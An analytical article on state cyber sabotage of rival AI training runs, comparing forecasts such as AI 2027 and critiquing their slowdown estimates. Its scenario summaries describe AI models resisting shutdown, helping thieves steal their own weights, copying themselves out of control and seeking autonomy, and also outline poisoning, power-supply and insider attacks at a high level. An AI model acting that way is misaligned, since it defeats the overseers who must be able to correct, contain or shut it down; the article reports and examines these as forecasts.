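# State cyber sabotage of rival AI training runs in short-timeline AGI scenarios

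## What does it mean to sabotage an AI training run?

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Sabotaging one means deliberately spoiling, slowing or stopping that computation. Most writers imagine a government doing this to a developer in a rival country. The idea comes largely from forecasts in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people) arrives in the late 2020s while the United States and China race to build it first. In many of those forecasts, one side hacks the other. Whether sabotage would work and how much a delay would change are partly engineering questions, and engineers know a fair amount about how training runs fail and how data centers keep running.

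The best-known forecast of this sort is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, represent the leading American and Chinese developers. In the story, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, while sabotage mostly fails or only causes delays.

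*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but presents its story as one of many possible futures. The authors explained in a November 2025 note on the AI 2027 website that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague forecast is more likely to come true but a detailed one puts forward specific hypotheses. Most of the story's numbers on hacking come from a companion paper, Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*.

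### What goes into a run and what comes out

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. The chips then feed it text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next guess, repeating this over an enormous amount of text. In a later phase, practice tasks such as coding problems replace the text, and the chips adjust the weights according to how well the model did. Training takes weeks or months. At intervals, the system saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume from the latest copy after a failure instead of starting over.

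*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to modern AI. Compute means either the stock of AI chips or the calculation they perform, and a cluster is a large set of chips networked to work on one job. A saboteur could attack any of these inputs, as well as the electricity and cooling the chips need, the code that implements the algorithms, and the researchers and engineers who maintain that code and run the operation.

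Training runs are tempting targets partly because they are expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, cited estimates of thousands of chip-years for OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since those models, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

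A training run produces two valuable things. The first is the trained weights, a file of several terabytes that gives anyone who copies it the model. RAND singled out weights for protection because a thief needs little more than the chips to run them, and avoids having to gather all the chips, data and know-how that went into training the original.

The other product is knowledge of how to build such models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it algorithmic insights; AI 2027 calls it algorithmic secrets. These secrets range from tens of thousands of lines of code to a sentence or two of conversation. They matter because better methods reduce the need for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model right away, while a stolen method can improve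 every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Dean also estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. If anything, this is an underestimate, since the figures given for the comparison (one kilobyte a month against two terabytes) differ by a factor of about two billion.

A training run may not have an end. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its model almost continuously by early 2027 and updates the weights every day. An attacker could slow such a developer's progress, but would have no launch date to disrupt.

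### Four kinds of attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges a state's options as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The next rungs, in order, are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, physical attacks on the same targets, and broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

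The escalation ladder groups the theft of weights with attacks that quietly spoil training, as covert sabotage. That grouping is reasonable for showing escalation but awkward for describing what an attack does to the victim's project, because theft leaves the victim's model as good as it was. It therefore makes sense to separate theft from sabotage and to treat general spying and general war as marginal cases, which leaves four kinds of hostile act.

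| Kind of attack | What the victim loses | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or secrets | Sole possession; the project itself carries on unharmed | Often hidden, though moving terabytes is easier to notice than a leaked idea |
| Covert degradation: tampering that makes a model or the research worse | Quality or speed, for no apparent reason | Hidden by design |
| Overt disruption by cyber means: an outage, deleted code, damaged equipment | Time, and sometimes hardware | Obvious at once, though the culprit may not be |
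| Kinetic strike: a physical attack, for example with missiles or drones | Buildings, chips, power supply, possibly lives | Obvious to everyone and hard to disown |

The line between covert and overt sabotage is blurry. Hendrycks and colleagues count cyberattacks that make chips fail more often as covert, even though the victim would certainly notice the failures. Such an attack stays covert only if the victim mistakes it for bad luck or bad engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues think training runs offer good cover for this because their outcomes are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. How good that cover is in practice depends on how closely developers watch their runs.

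Different kinds of sabotage also call for different defenses. An air gap, meaning that a system has no network connection to the outside world, makes remote hacking much harder, but it offers no protection against a missile and too little against a bribed employee. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, include destroying chip supply chains as well as data centers among the violent forms of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because they expect less extreme methods to be enough.

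Their paper relies heavily on that expectation. Its main thesis is that states will be deterred from a dash for AI dominance because they know that rivals would sabotage it. For this to hold, sabotage must be, in their words, "relatively easy". One can test that claim without settling whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

### RAND's five security levels

Nearly everyone who writes about attacks on AI developers uses RAND's scale, which pairs five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number and in any weaker class. RAND's spending figures for attackers are per operation.

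| Level | Attacker it should stop | Team | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security training | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a modest or untargeted effort | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with good access | Months | $1 million |
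| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, including specialists in human spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The budgets omit much of what makes states dangerous. Attackers at the top two levels also have legal cover, access to communications networks, and existing infrastructure, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. The budget rises a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but the SL5 class covers only the handful they care about most. If leaders believed in AGI, an attack on a rival's AGI project would presumably be among that handful. RAND says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their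 attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one about which someone could plausibly make that claim.

RAND built the scale to measure protection against theft, which seriously limits its use for sabotage. The 2024 report mentions the integrity of a model (nobody has altered it) and its availability (it keeps running) but leaves both out of scope. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss them only where they bear on secrecy. The attacker classes carry over well enough, because a team of 1,000 with a billion dollars is formidable whatever it is trying to do, but the security levels carry over less well. Dean, for instance, describes the main hurdle to SL3 for weights as restricting the fast internet connections that lead out of a data center. That hampers a thief who has to move terabytes, but it would do much less against someone who wants to insert a small change. It would do nothing against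 someone who cuts the power, which could be easy even at a data center that deserves its SL4 rating.

A single security level can mislead even when it covers only theft, so Dean rates weights and secrets separately, as does RAND's 2026 report. In Dean's version, a developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal them within two months. To reach that level for secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of the past month's research. A company might well be at SL4 for weights and SL2 for secrets.

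### Why a state might do it

Governments have long spied on foreign technology companies without trying to wreck them. In the scenarios, AI is different because it speeds up AI research.

AI 2027 expresses this as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company does a week and a half of ordinary research in a week. The multiplier covers only better methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to these and the other half to adding chips.

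The multiplier increases the value of a lead, meaning how far one project is ahead of another in calendar months. A six-month lead is worth nine months of unaided research at a multiplier of 1.5 and more than twelve years at a multiplier of 25. AI 2027 concludes that the leading country would by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a strategic monopoly, in which one state's superiority is so complete that even its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. They expect states to consider preventive action before that happens, and they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

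On this reasoning, both theft and delay become more valuable. A thief can use a stolen model to do research, not just copy it as a product. In the scenario AI 2027, China could raise its research speed by nearly 50 percent in early 2026 by stealing OpenBrain's current model. Delay becomes more valuable to a saboteur because a project running at high speed would have done years of work in each month it loses.

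Dean measures an attack by its sabotage slowdown, the percentage by which it lowers the rival's progress multiplier. A 10 percent slowdown turns a multiplier of 20 into 18 and, if it lasts three months, sets the victim back about nine days. Because the scenario's attackers are increasingly AIs, Dean also measures their skill by their hacking horizon. This is the length of hacking task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a top five-person team would need.

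All of this assumes, as the scenarios do, that AI can greatly speed up AI research, which is disputed. Experiments need chips and time, so an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for results. AI 2027 accepts much of this objection. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster. AI 2027 also warns that a large speedup may not last. If ordinary science would have reached its limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days, after which a follower could start to catch up. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much less grounded after 2026, and considers it plausible that events could run up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

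States would have some motive for sabotage even if AI research didn't explode. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could pull out of reach if its research outpaced everyone else's for long enough. Barnett and Scher, who are considerably uncertain whether states will end up holding each other back by threatening sabotage, add that states may fear not only losing the race but also a rival building an AI that nobody can control. That second fear doesn't depend on who is ahead or by how much, and it gives a state a reason to stop the rival's model but not to steal it.

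## How do late-2020s AGI scenarios portray attacks between the United States and China?

In the scenarios, governments both steal and sabotage, usually with theft first and sabotage as retaliation. Most of the thefts succeed, but the sabotage usually achieves less than the attackers hoped. In AI 2027 and two later scenarios, the longest stated delay from a single cyberattack is one month.

### A theft and a failed reprisal

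The sequence in AI 2027 begins in mid-2026. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese leadership starts to pool the country's AI research and builds a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there. Chinese intelligence prepares to steal OpenBrain's weights but expects only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. The leaders therefore argue about whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

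In AI 2027, China holds off on stealing a model from OpenBrain until the company has Agent-2. By January 2027, Agent-2 is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know what the model can do, but the project also contains several spies, some of them coerced. Beijing orders the theft in February. The thieves use an insider's access to get into the servers and take the weights in under two hours. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic flags an unusual transfer, which is enough to reveal a state operation but not to prevent the theft. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places.

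The American president retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these "fail to do serious, immediate damage". The only reason given is that the zone's operators have by then cut its outside connections and sealed off its parts from one another. The zone now holds 40 percent of China's AI compute, equivalent to about two million top-end 2024 chips. The explanation is thin because it leaves out the other 60 percent, some of which DeepCent also uses, and the story doesn't describe what the American hackers tried. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan.

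The theft also makes DeepCent's systems more reliable, which matters for later sabotage. DeepCent had been training on a mixture of chip types, which made its code slow and prone to failure. Fixing such problems mostly takes effort and testing, which Agent-2 can supply, and within about a month DeepCent's systems run almost as reliably as American ones.

OpenBrain closes most of its data centers' external connections. It keeps the fast links between sites that train together because throttling them would slow the work too much. By May, copying out its next model by the same method would take more than three months.

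### August and October: the talk turns to missiles

In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027, with a progress multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. Both governments draw up contingency plans. The White House considers seizing the data centers of smaller American AI companies and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. It also asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic strikes on Chinese data centers as a last resort.

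In Beijing, the doves want to make a second attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically breaking into a data center. The hawks want action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. Neither government plans another round of cyber sabotage, although China is worried enough about it to keep chips at poorly protected sites out of the DeepCent project.

By October, OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. They ask a new Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to stop using the model. Less worried researchers and executives reply that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government negotiates a last-minute treaty or sabotages the Chinese project, and that sabotage would probably require kinetic strikes.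 They consider both options extreme and unlikely.

In AI 2027, the people who argue that only missiles would work also want to keep developing AI, so they have a reason to make the alternatives look bad. The story includes no independent intelligence assessment that agrees with them, and in one of its two endings, hackers later slow DeepCent considerably without any missile strikes.

### Two endings, two roles for sabotage

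AI 2027 splits into different endings at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In November 2027, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, tries to persuade officials to give it more autonomy by presenting what it could then do, including "untraceable cyberattacks on China". The story never shows such an attack, and DeepCent's slip from two months behind to three is not caused by one.

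The arms buildup of 2028 includes ideas for small drones that spies could smuggle in and launch at data centers from a few kilometers away, but nobody uses the drones either. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, settle the two countries' rivalry between themselves, and the successor they design together kills nearly everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. The switch slows OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 had a progress multiplier of 70 and Safer-1 barely reaches 20. In November 2027, with DeepCent narrowing the gap, the president tries to protect the American lead by merging the other leading American projects into OpenBrain. By December the lead is gone, but the merger has left OpenBrain with five times DeepCent's compute.

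The main text describes the cyber contest at this point as a deadlock. But in a footnote, both sides hack each other with partial success, and American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent. This is partly because DeepCent has to test its datasets repeatedly in case someone has poisoned them by planting harmful examples in the training data. OpenBrain loses less because it has more compute to spare, and because DeepCent has everything in one place and so has to guard more carefully against a single failure that would stop all of it.

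By February 2028 the slowdown has reached 40 percent. The United States can now use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to disrupt the zone, and they focus on what has to come in from outside: new chips, electricity and other supplies, and the few people who still work there. American hackers had little effect on the same zone a year earlier. The air gap still holds, but the attackers are far more capable and no longer rely on getting through it.

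Even so, sabotage does not do much to decide who leads. The bigger shifts in the story have other causes.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | Too few chips |
| August 2027 | Two months behind | Stolen weights and secrets |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | OpenBrain presses on with Agent-4 and builds Agent-5 |
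| December 2027, slowdown ending | About level | OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind, with a multiplier of 150 against 200 | OpenBrain's larger stock of compute |

The slowdown ending explicitly attributes the American recovery to compute, and mentions sabotage only as something that increasingly favors the side already ahead. The contest continues even after a 40 percent slowdown. China makes vague threats of war, both countries start building robot armies, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028.

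### An attack on the power supply

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five possible futures. One of them, "Arms Race", has the most successful single cyberattack in this literature. It closely resembles AI 2027, which came out three months earlier. Both have a Chinese AI zone beside a giant power station, spies who wait for a better model because they expect only one chance, and a secret American circle of 200 people. They are similar enough that they should not count as independent forecasts.

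In "Arms Race", China steals the weights of several models in early 2027, just before the leading American developers move into new air-gapped data centers. An insider with two years at the company helps. The United States soon discovers the breach but keeps it secret. It vets AI company staff, tightens export controls, and has its military hackers look for weaknesses in China's digital infrastructure and AI research hubs.

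American hackers retaliate about a year later, in February 2028, by disabling much of the power supply to China's main AI site, which sets Chinese progress back by a month. China responds by disrupting the electricity grids near American data centers, but gas-powered backup generators limit the damage.

The attack in "Arms Race" may achieve more than the failed reprisal in AI 2027 because the attackers have a year to prepare and target electricity instead of computers. Özcan and colleagues do not show how they arrived at a month, or say whether it represents repair time, lost training or both. They also give the Americans working backup power but leave the Chinese site without enough of it, and do not explain why a government that built a national megaproject beside a dam would not have installed enough generators. If China had prepared as well as the Americans, the figure might have been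 a few days instead of a month.

In the story, the attacks have a much larger political effect than a technical one. China was already falling behind, and after losing the exchange, its president concludes that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. In July 2028 he proposes a joint pause on military AI, tied to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because it could not verify compliance.

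"Arms Race" then splits into two endings, and AI infrastructure comes under attack in both. In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan, and the island's leading chip factories burn soon after thousands of American drones launch from hidden caches. As the war turns against China, its president orders precision strikes on several American data centers, and some of them hit. The strikes are meant mainly to cut off the AI that American forces are using in the fighting, rather than to slow the next training run. The United States hits data centers in mainland China and warns that it will treat any further attack on American data centers as a nuclear first strike.

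In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action. China and the United States reach a truce in which the US agrees not to target Chinese infrastructure. Cyberattacks on AI facilities still occur whenever one side accuses the other of cheating, and threats of missile strikes follow. Neither government carries out these threats because neither is willing to escalate based on intelligence it cannot verify.

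### When many countries attack the leader

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) mainly changes the original story by making three American companies nearly level and having Agent-4 resist being shut down. It keeps the 2027 dates so that other changes do not complicate the comparison. The scenario is no more independent than "Arms Race", because Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape it and Juijn gave feedback.

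China again steals Agent-2 early in the year. This time the White House sends more security staff to the American companies, and the story mentions no cyber reprisal. In October China also steals Agent-4, without OpenBrain noticing. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it lets the thieves in so that it can run somewhere else.

When the American government orders Agent-4 shut down as probably misaligned, DeepCent freezes its own copies too, partly for fear that the model might sabotage its new owners. Before the freeze takes full effect, Agent-4 copies itself to computers around the world. In November it leaks its weights to the public and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, India, Brazil and Pakistan, decline an American offer of compute that comes with inspections and cautiously start using Agent-4.

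In the AI Futures Project scenario, several countries then use Agent-4 to hack American AI projects and slow them as much as they can. The scenario does not specify how much the attacks slow these projects. American counterattacks do only temporary damage, because Agent-4 is still a better hacker than Elara-3, the best American model, and helps the countries hosting it recover quickly.

On December 4 an Iranian drone swarm strikes a major American-owned data center in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it acted to slow the American "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration of AI research by AI, and promises more attacks until the United States halts. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops, although it has just regained a narrow lead. Elara-3 persuades the government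 to negotiate. The resulting treaty begins by shutting down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI compute, far more than any cyber or drone attack shuts down in these scenarios.

Kokotajlo found this sequence a bit too fast and optimistic. In his comments, he suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have broken out. He still takes the pattern seriously because events like these happen "quite often" in the tabletop exercises his group runs. That is some evidence about how people play the game, though they face no real consequences for escalating.

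### Futures in which nobody sabotages training

Sabotage is not a fixture of every forecast. Özcan and colleagues also describe futures in which neither government attacks the other's training runs.

In "The Plateau", AI progress levels off by late 2026, and defense analysts stop expecting a decisive military edge from it. Both countries keep investing in AI for cyber operations, but as one priority among many. In "Big AI", much more capable systems transform the economy but are not militarily decisive, and China stops short of an all-out arms race.

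"Diplomacy" is the most interesting of the three because its AI becomes dangerous. In 2027 a commercial model called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and starts running scams. The damage is small, but it frightens governments enough to move them toward cooperation, and the American and Chinese leaders later agree to limit public releases. Nobody tries to sabotage a training run, but a country outside the eventual treaty tries to steal a company's weights in the early 2030s. The theft fails, although investigators find that two researchers had been blackmailed into revealing important algorithmic insights.

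Sabotage in these scenarios therefore requires capable AI and leaders who expect it to bring a decisive advantage and fear their rival more than the technology. A reader who doubts either condition about leaders has reason to doubt the attacks too, however easy they might be to carry out.

### Why the attacks fall short

The scenarios offer several explanations for disappointing sabotage, and these do not all apply to the same attacks.

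The official reason the February 2027 sabotage fails is that its target is isolated. But even an air-gapped site needs electricity, chips and staff, and attackers in both AI 2027 and "Arms Race" succeed by targeting those. Isolation also slows the defender, and the 25 and 40 percent slowdowns include the effect of DeepCent's own precautions.

Suspicion can similarly waste a victim's effort, even without any tampering. In "Arms Race", China fears poisoned data, so it avoids using the stolen models directly in its military operations and instead uses them to help train its own models.

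In *AI 2027*, China starts building its Centralized Development Zone in mid-2026, and the United States does not attack until Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2. By then, China's most valuable chips are behind an air gap. An earlier attack would have met weaker defenses, but it would have been unprovoked and aimed at a project that was still six months behind. No American president in these scenarios seriously considers such an attack.

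In the AI Futures Project scenario, quick recovery limits the damage from attacks because a better AI repairs what a weaker one breaks. In "Arms Race", backup generators serve the same purpose more cheaply. In AI 2027, copies of Agent-4 also attack OpenBrain's own network around the clock to find weaknesses, which other copies patch. Where AI does the repairs, this protection depends on the victim having AI about as good as the attacker's. In the slowdown ending, China's losses grow once the Americans pull ahead.

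None of these scenarios gives continuous training as the reason an attack failed, although OpenBrain's training never really stops. OpenBrain's chips are also spread across campuses around the country, but this dispersal is credited only indirectly, through the remark that DeepCent's concentration makes it more vulnerable to a single failure. Dispersal also has a drawback, because spies could tap the cables that join the campuses, and a footnote in AI 2027 leaves open whether those cables are fully secure.

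Fear of escalation, by contrast, explains why some attacks never happen. It keeps the Pentagon from acting on its plans in 2027 and deters both sides in "Multipolar World". But it doesn't prevent attacks in "Hot War", where China's president is already losing, or in the AI Futures Project scenario, where Iran expects the United States to leave it behind for good. The scenarios seem to share the assumption that a government with little left to lose will eventually use missiles or drones.

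The scenarios offer no way to test these explanations. A writer could reverse the result of February 2027 by giving the Americans one well-placed engineer in the zone, and nothing else in the plot would contradict the change. The scenarios can show which facts matter, such as how much of a project is air-gapped and whether its generators work, but they cannot establish those facts.

### What has happened to the dates

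Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates back since publishing AI 2027. According to a July 2025 note on its website, changes to their model had pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding work of a top AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. A December 2025 note adds that Lifland's own median had been 2030 even at publication, once he allowed for factors outside the model. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered 2027 a leading possibility for superhuman AI, and argued that much of its new scenario would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, so that the speed of the final acceleration matters more than the year it starts.

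A later AGI date could change the sabotage more than the rest of the plot. In AI 2027, the share of China's AI compute inside its Centralized Development Zone rises from zero at the end of 2025 to about 70 percent two years later. American hackers attacking in early 2026 would therefore act before the zone existed, while those attacking at the end of 2027 would have to get through its defenses to reach most of China's AI chips. If AGI comes in 2030 and China starts building on the original schedule, it will have had three more years to move chips into the zone, stock spare parts and install backup power. If China also starts late, the Americans could again attack before the zone is ready. The calendar year matters less than whether the defenses are in place before the other side decides to attack.

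## How much delay does AI 2027 assign to sabotage, and on what evidence?

The AI 2027 story gives percentages for sabotage only in its slowdown ending. The full set is in Dean's companion forecast, which covers the race ending through December 2027. By then, American attacks have lowered DeepCent's progress multiplier by 40 percent, and Chinese attacks have lowered OpenBrain's by 5 percent. Because research accelerates so fast in the scenario, the 40 percent reduction delays DeepCent by less than three weeks. The evidence for this estimate is thin, consisting of one poll question with about ten respondents and a good deal of judgment.

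### The slowdown table

| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's slowdown | DeepCent's multiplier | Without sabotage | OpenBrain's slowdown | OpenBrain's multiplier | Without sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1.5 | 1.53 | 1% | 2 | 2.02 |
| April 2027 | 3% | 4 | 4.12 | 2% | 5 | 5.10 |
| August 2027 | 10% | 10 | 11.1 | 3% | 25 | 25.8 |
| December 2027 | 40% | 200 | 333 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,053 |

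The forecast's multipliers already include the effect of sabotage. A company's multiplier without sabotage would be its forecast multiplier divided by one minus the slowdown. In December 2027, American attacks slow DeepCent by 40 percent, so its multiplier of 200 would otherwise have been 200 / 0.6, or about 333. OpenBrain's slowdown is 5 percent, so its multiplier of 1,000 would have been 1,000 / 0.95, or about 1,053. For December 2024 and December 2025, Dean puts both slowdowns below 1 percent.

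Dean formally defines sabotage success as the percentage of the rival's multiplier that the attacker prevents "from increasing from one period to the next". Read literally, this could mean a share of the growth since the previous date instead of a share of the whole multiplier. The difference is small in December 2027 because almost all of DeepCent's multiplier is recent growth. Its unsabotaged multiplier would be about 327 if the percentage applies only to growth, and 333 if it applies to the whole. Dean probably meant a share of the whole, since a worked example in one of the forecast's footnotes fits only that reading.

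A project slowed by 40 percent loses twelve days' worth of research in a 30-day month. The resulting delay depends on how quickly its research is speeding up, because an accelerating project soon makes up for work it lost when it was slower. If DeepCent's multiplier would otherwise have grown at a steady rate between the dates in the table, sabotage puts DeepCent about 13 days behind schedule in August 2027 and about 18 days behind in December. The percentage slowdown quadruples over that period, but the delay grows by less than half because the multiplier is doubling every three and a half weeks by December. OpenBrain's 5 percent slowdown in December amounts to less than two days.

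These percentages don't cover all the harm an attack could do. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so switching off chips would lower it even if the code stayed intact. But it covers only better methods, so the table would show only part of the harm from blocking the arrival of new chips.

Sabotage also accounts for little of the difference in research speed between the two companies for most of the story. In August 2027 OpenBrain's algorithmic research is 2.5 times as fast as DeepCent's, and without attacks it would still be 2.3 times as fast. AI 2027 attributes the difference mainly to China's shortage of compute. In December OpenBrain's research is 5 times as fast, but would be 3.2 times as fast without attacks, so by then sabotage accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

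Dean explains the rising figures by describing how the contest escalates. In 2026 there is only minor data poisoning. After Agent-2 is stolen in early 2027, both countries attack in earnest. At first they try to stay hidden, because an undetected bug can delay the victim's work for weeks or months, but later they care less about being noticed. China's air gaps and internal barriers keep its project going, but by December the American AIs are far enough ahead to slow it by 40 percent anyway. Dean tentatively expects conditions to favor defense on both sides through 2028, so the table may end when the slowdown is at its highest.

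The percentages don't fully match the story. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's loss reaches 40 percent only in February 2028, which makes some sense because OpenBrain has given up Agent-4, a much better hacker. But the race ending, which the table is supposed to match, attributes none of DeepCent's growing lag to sabotage.

Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that real events had been moving roughly 65 percent as fast as those in AI 2027. At that pace, the event in the table's last row would happen around spring 2029. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it.

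### A footnote that does not match

In Dean's worked example, which clarifies the definition, China slowed OpenBrain's progress multiplier in August 2027 to 25, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a 10 percent slowdown, but the table lists 3 percent, which would make the unsabotaged multiplier about 25.8.

Ten percent is the figure for American attacks on DeepCent in the same month, so Dean most likely took the number from the wrong line. The footnote might instead be left over from an earlier draft with different numbers. The surrounding text also supports the table. It says Chinese attacks are weaker than American ones because China's AIs are significantly worse at hacking.

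The difference is about two days of research a month, which hardly matters to OpenBrain but matters more for the forecast's reasoning. In August 2027 OpenBrain's AI has a hacking horizon four times as long as DeepCent's. If each side nevertheless slowed the other by 10 percent, this advantage would not have helped the Americans, yet the forecast relies on hacking advantages to explain why the United States is so far ahead in December.

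### The poll behind the curve

The outside evidence for the curve comes from a forecasting session on AI security that FAR.Labs, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers, held over Zoom on January 23, 2025. It had ten participants and a 90 percent response rate, so probably nine people answered. Dean says respondents in the forecast's polls answered anonymously, and describes them only as security professionals at AI security workshops.

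Participants imagined a cyberwar in which the United States and China were sabotaging each other's AI development and China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day. They estimated how long the American AI's horizon would have to be for the United States to gain at least an extra month of lead within three months. The pooled answer was 23.2 days, about 23 times China's horizon. Dean interprets this as an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times, and treats a month gained in three as a slowdown of about 33 percent.

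That conversion is reasonable but a little low, because both countries are attacking in the question and the extra month is the United States' net gain. If Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 5 percent over the same three months, American attacks would have to slow DeepCent by about 38 percent to produce that gain.

A bigger problem is that Dean doesn't explain how the answers were pooled. Answers to a question like this can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, and an ordinary average then depends heavily on the highest one. If eight people had answered 10 and one had answered 130, the average would have been 23. A median of 23 would have been much better evidence of agreement. The range of 10 to 50 could reflect the spread of the answers, or just Dean's sense of how seriously to take them.

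Even if the nine answers were pooled sensibly, they are too few to give a precise estimate. If individual answers typically differed from the middle by a factor of five in either direction, which wouldn't be surprising here, the 95 percent confidence interval for the required advantage that a larger group of similar people would give runs from about 7 times to about 80 times. The United States would already be more than halfway to the low figure in August 2027, but it wouldn't have reached the high one even in December.

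That range only accounts for chance in who was on the call. The whole group could also be wrong in the same direction, because nobody has observed a cyberwar between two AI projects, and an expert on breaking into networks may know little about how long a training run takes to recover from a break-in. The question also omits facts that would surely matter, such as whether China's chips are air-gapped and whether the attackers have an insider.

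Dean used some of the forecast's other poll results as rough starting points. The same ten people gave a 46.9 percent chance that the American government would learn of a theft of model weights within a month, and Dean adjusted this upward and assumed that it would. This is a fair way to use a small poll in a scenario, which needs some number, but it means that the slowdown table is mostly one forecaster's judgment and the poll is a weak check on part of it.

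I would trust the poll only to show that a small group with some relevant knowledge thought a side would need far more than equal hacking ability to gain one month in three.

That seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that sabotage would be relatively easy, although they include missile strikes and attacks on power plants, which the participants were not considering.

### From one answer to a whole curve

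In the poll, an advantage of about 23 times corresponds to a slowdown of about 33 percent. Dean extends this single data point to the other dates using the forecast's own figures for hacking ability.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | American advantage | DeepCent's slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 times | under 1% |
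| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% |

The last two rows fit the poll fairly well. Slowdown rises by a similar amount each time the advantage doubles, and a line through the August figure and the poll's answer would give about 43 percent at an advantage of 50 times. But 50 is the top of Dean's range, and if that is the requirement, the expected slowdown in December is 33 percent rather than 40.

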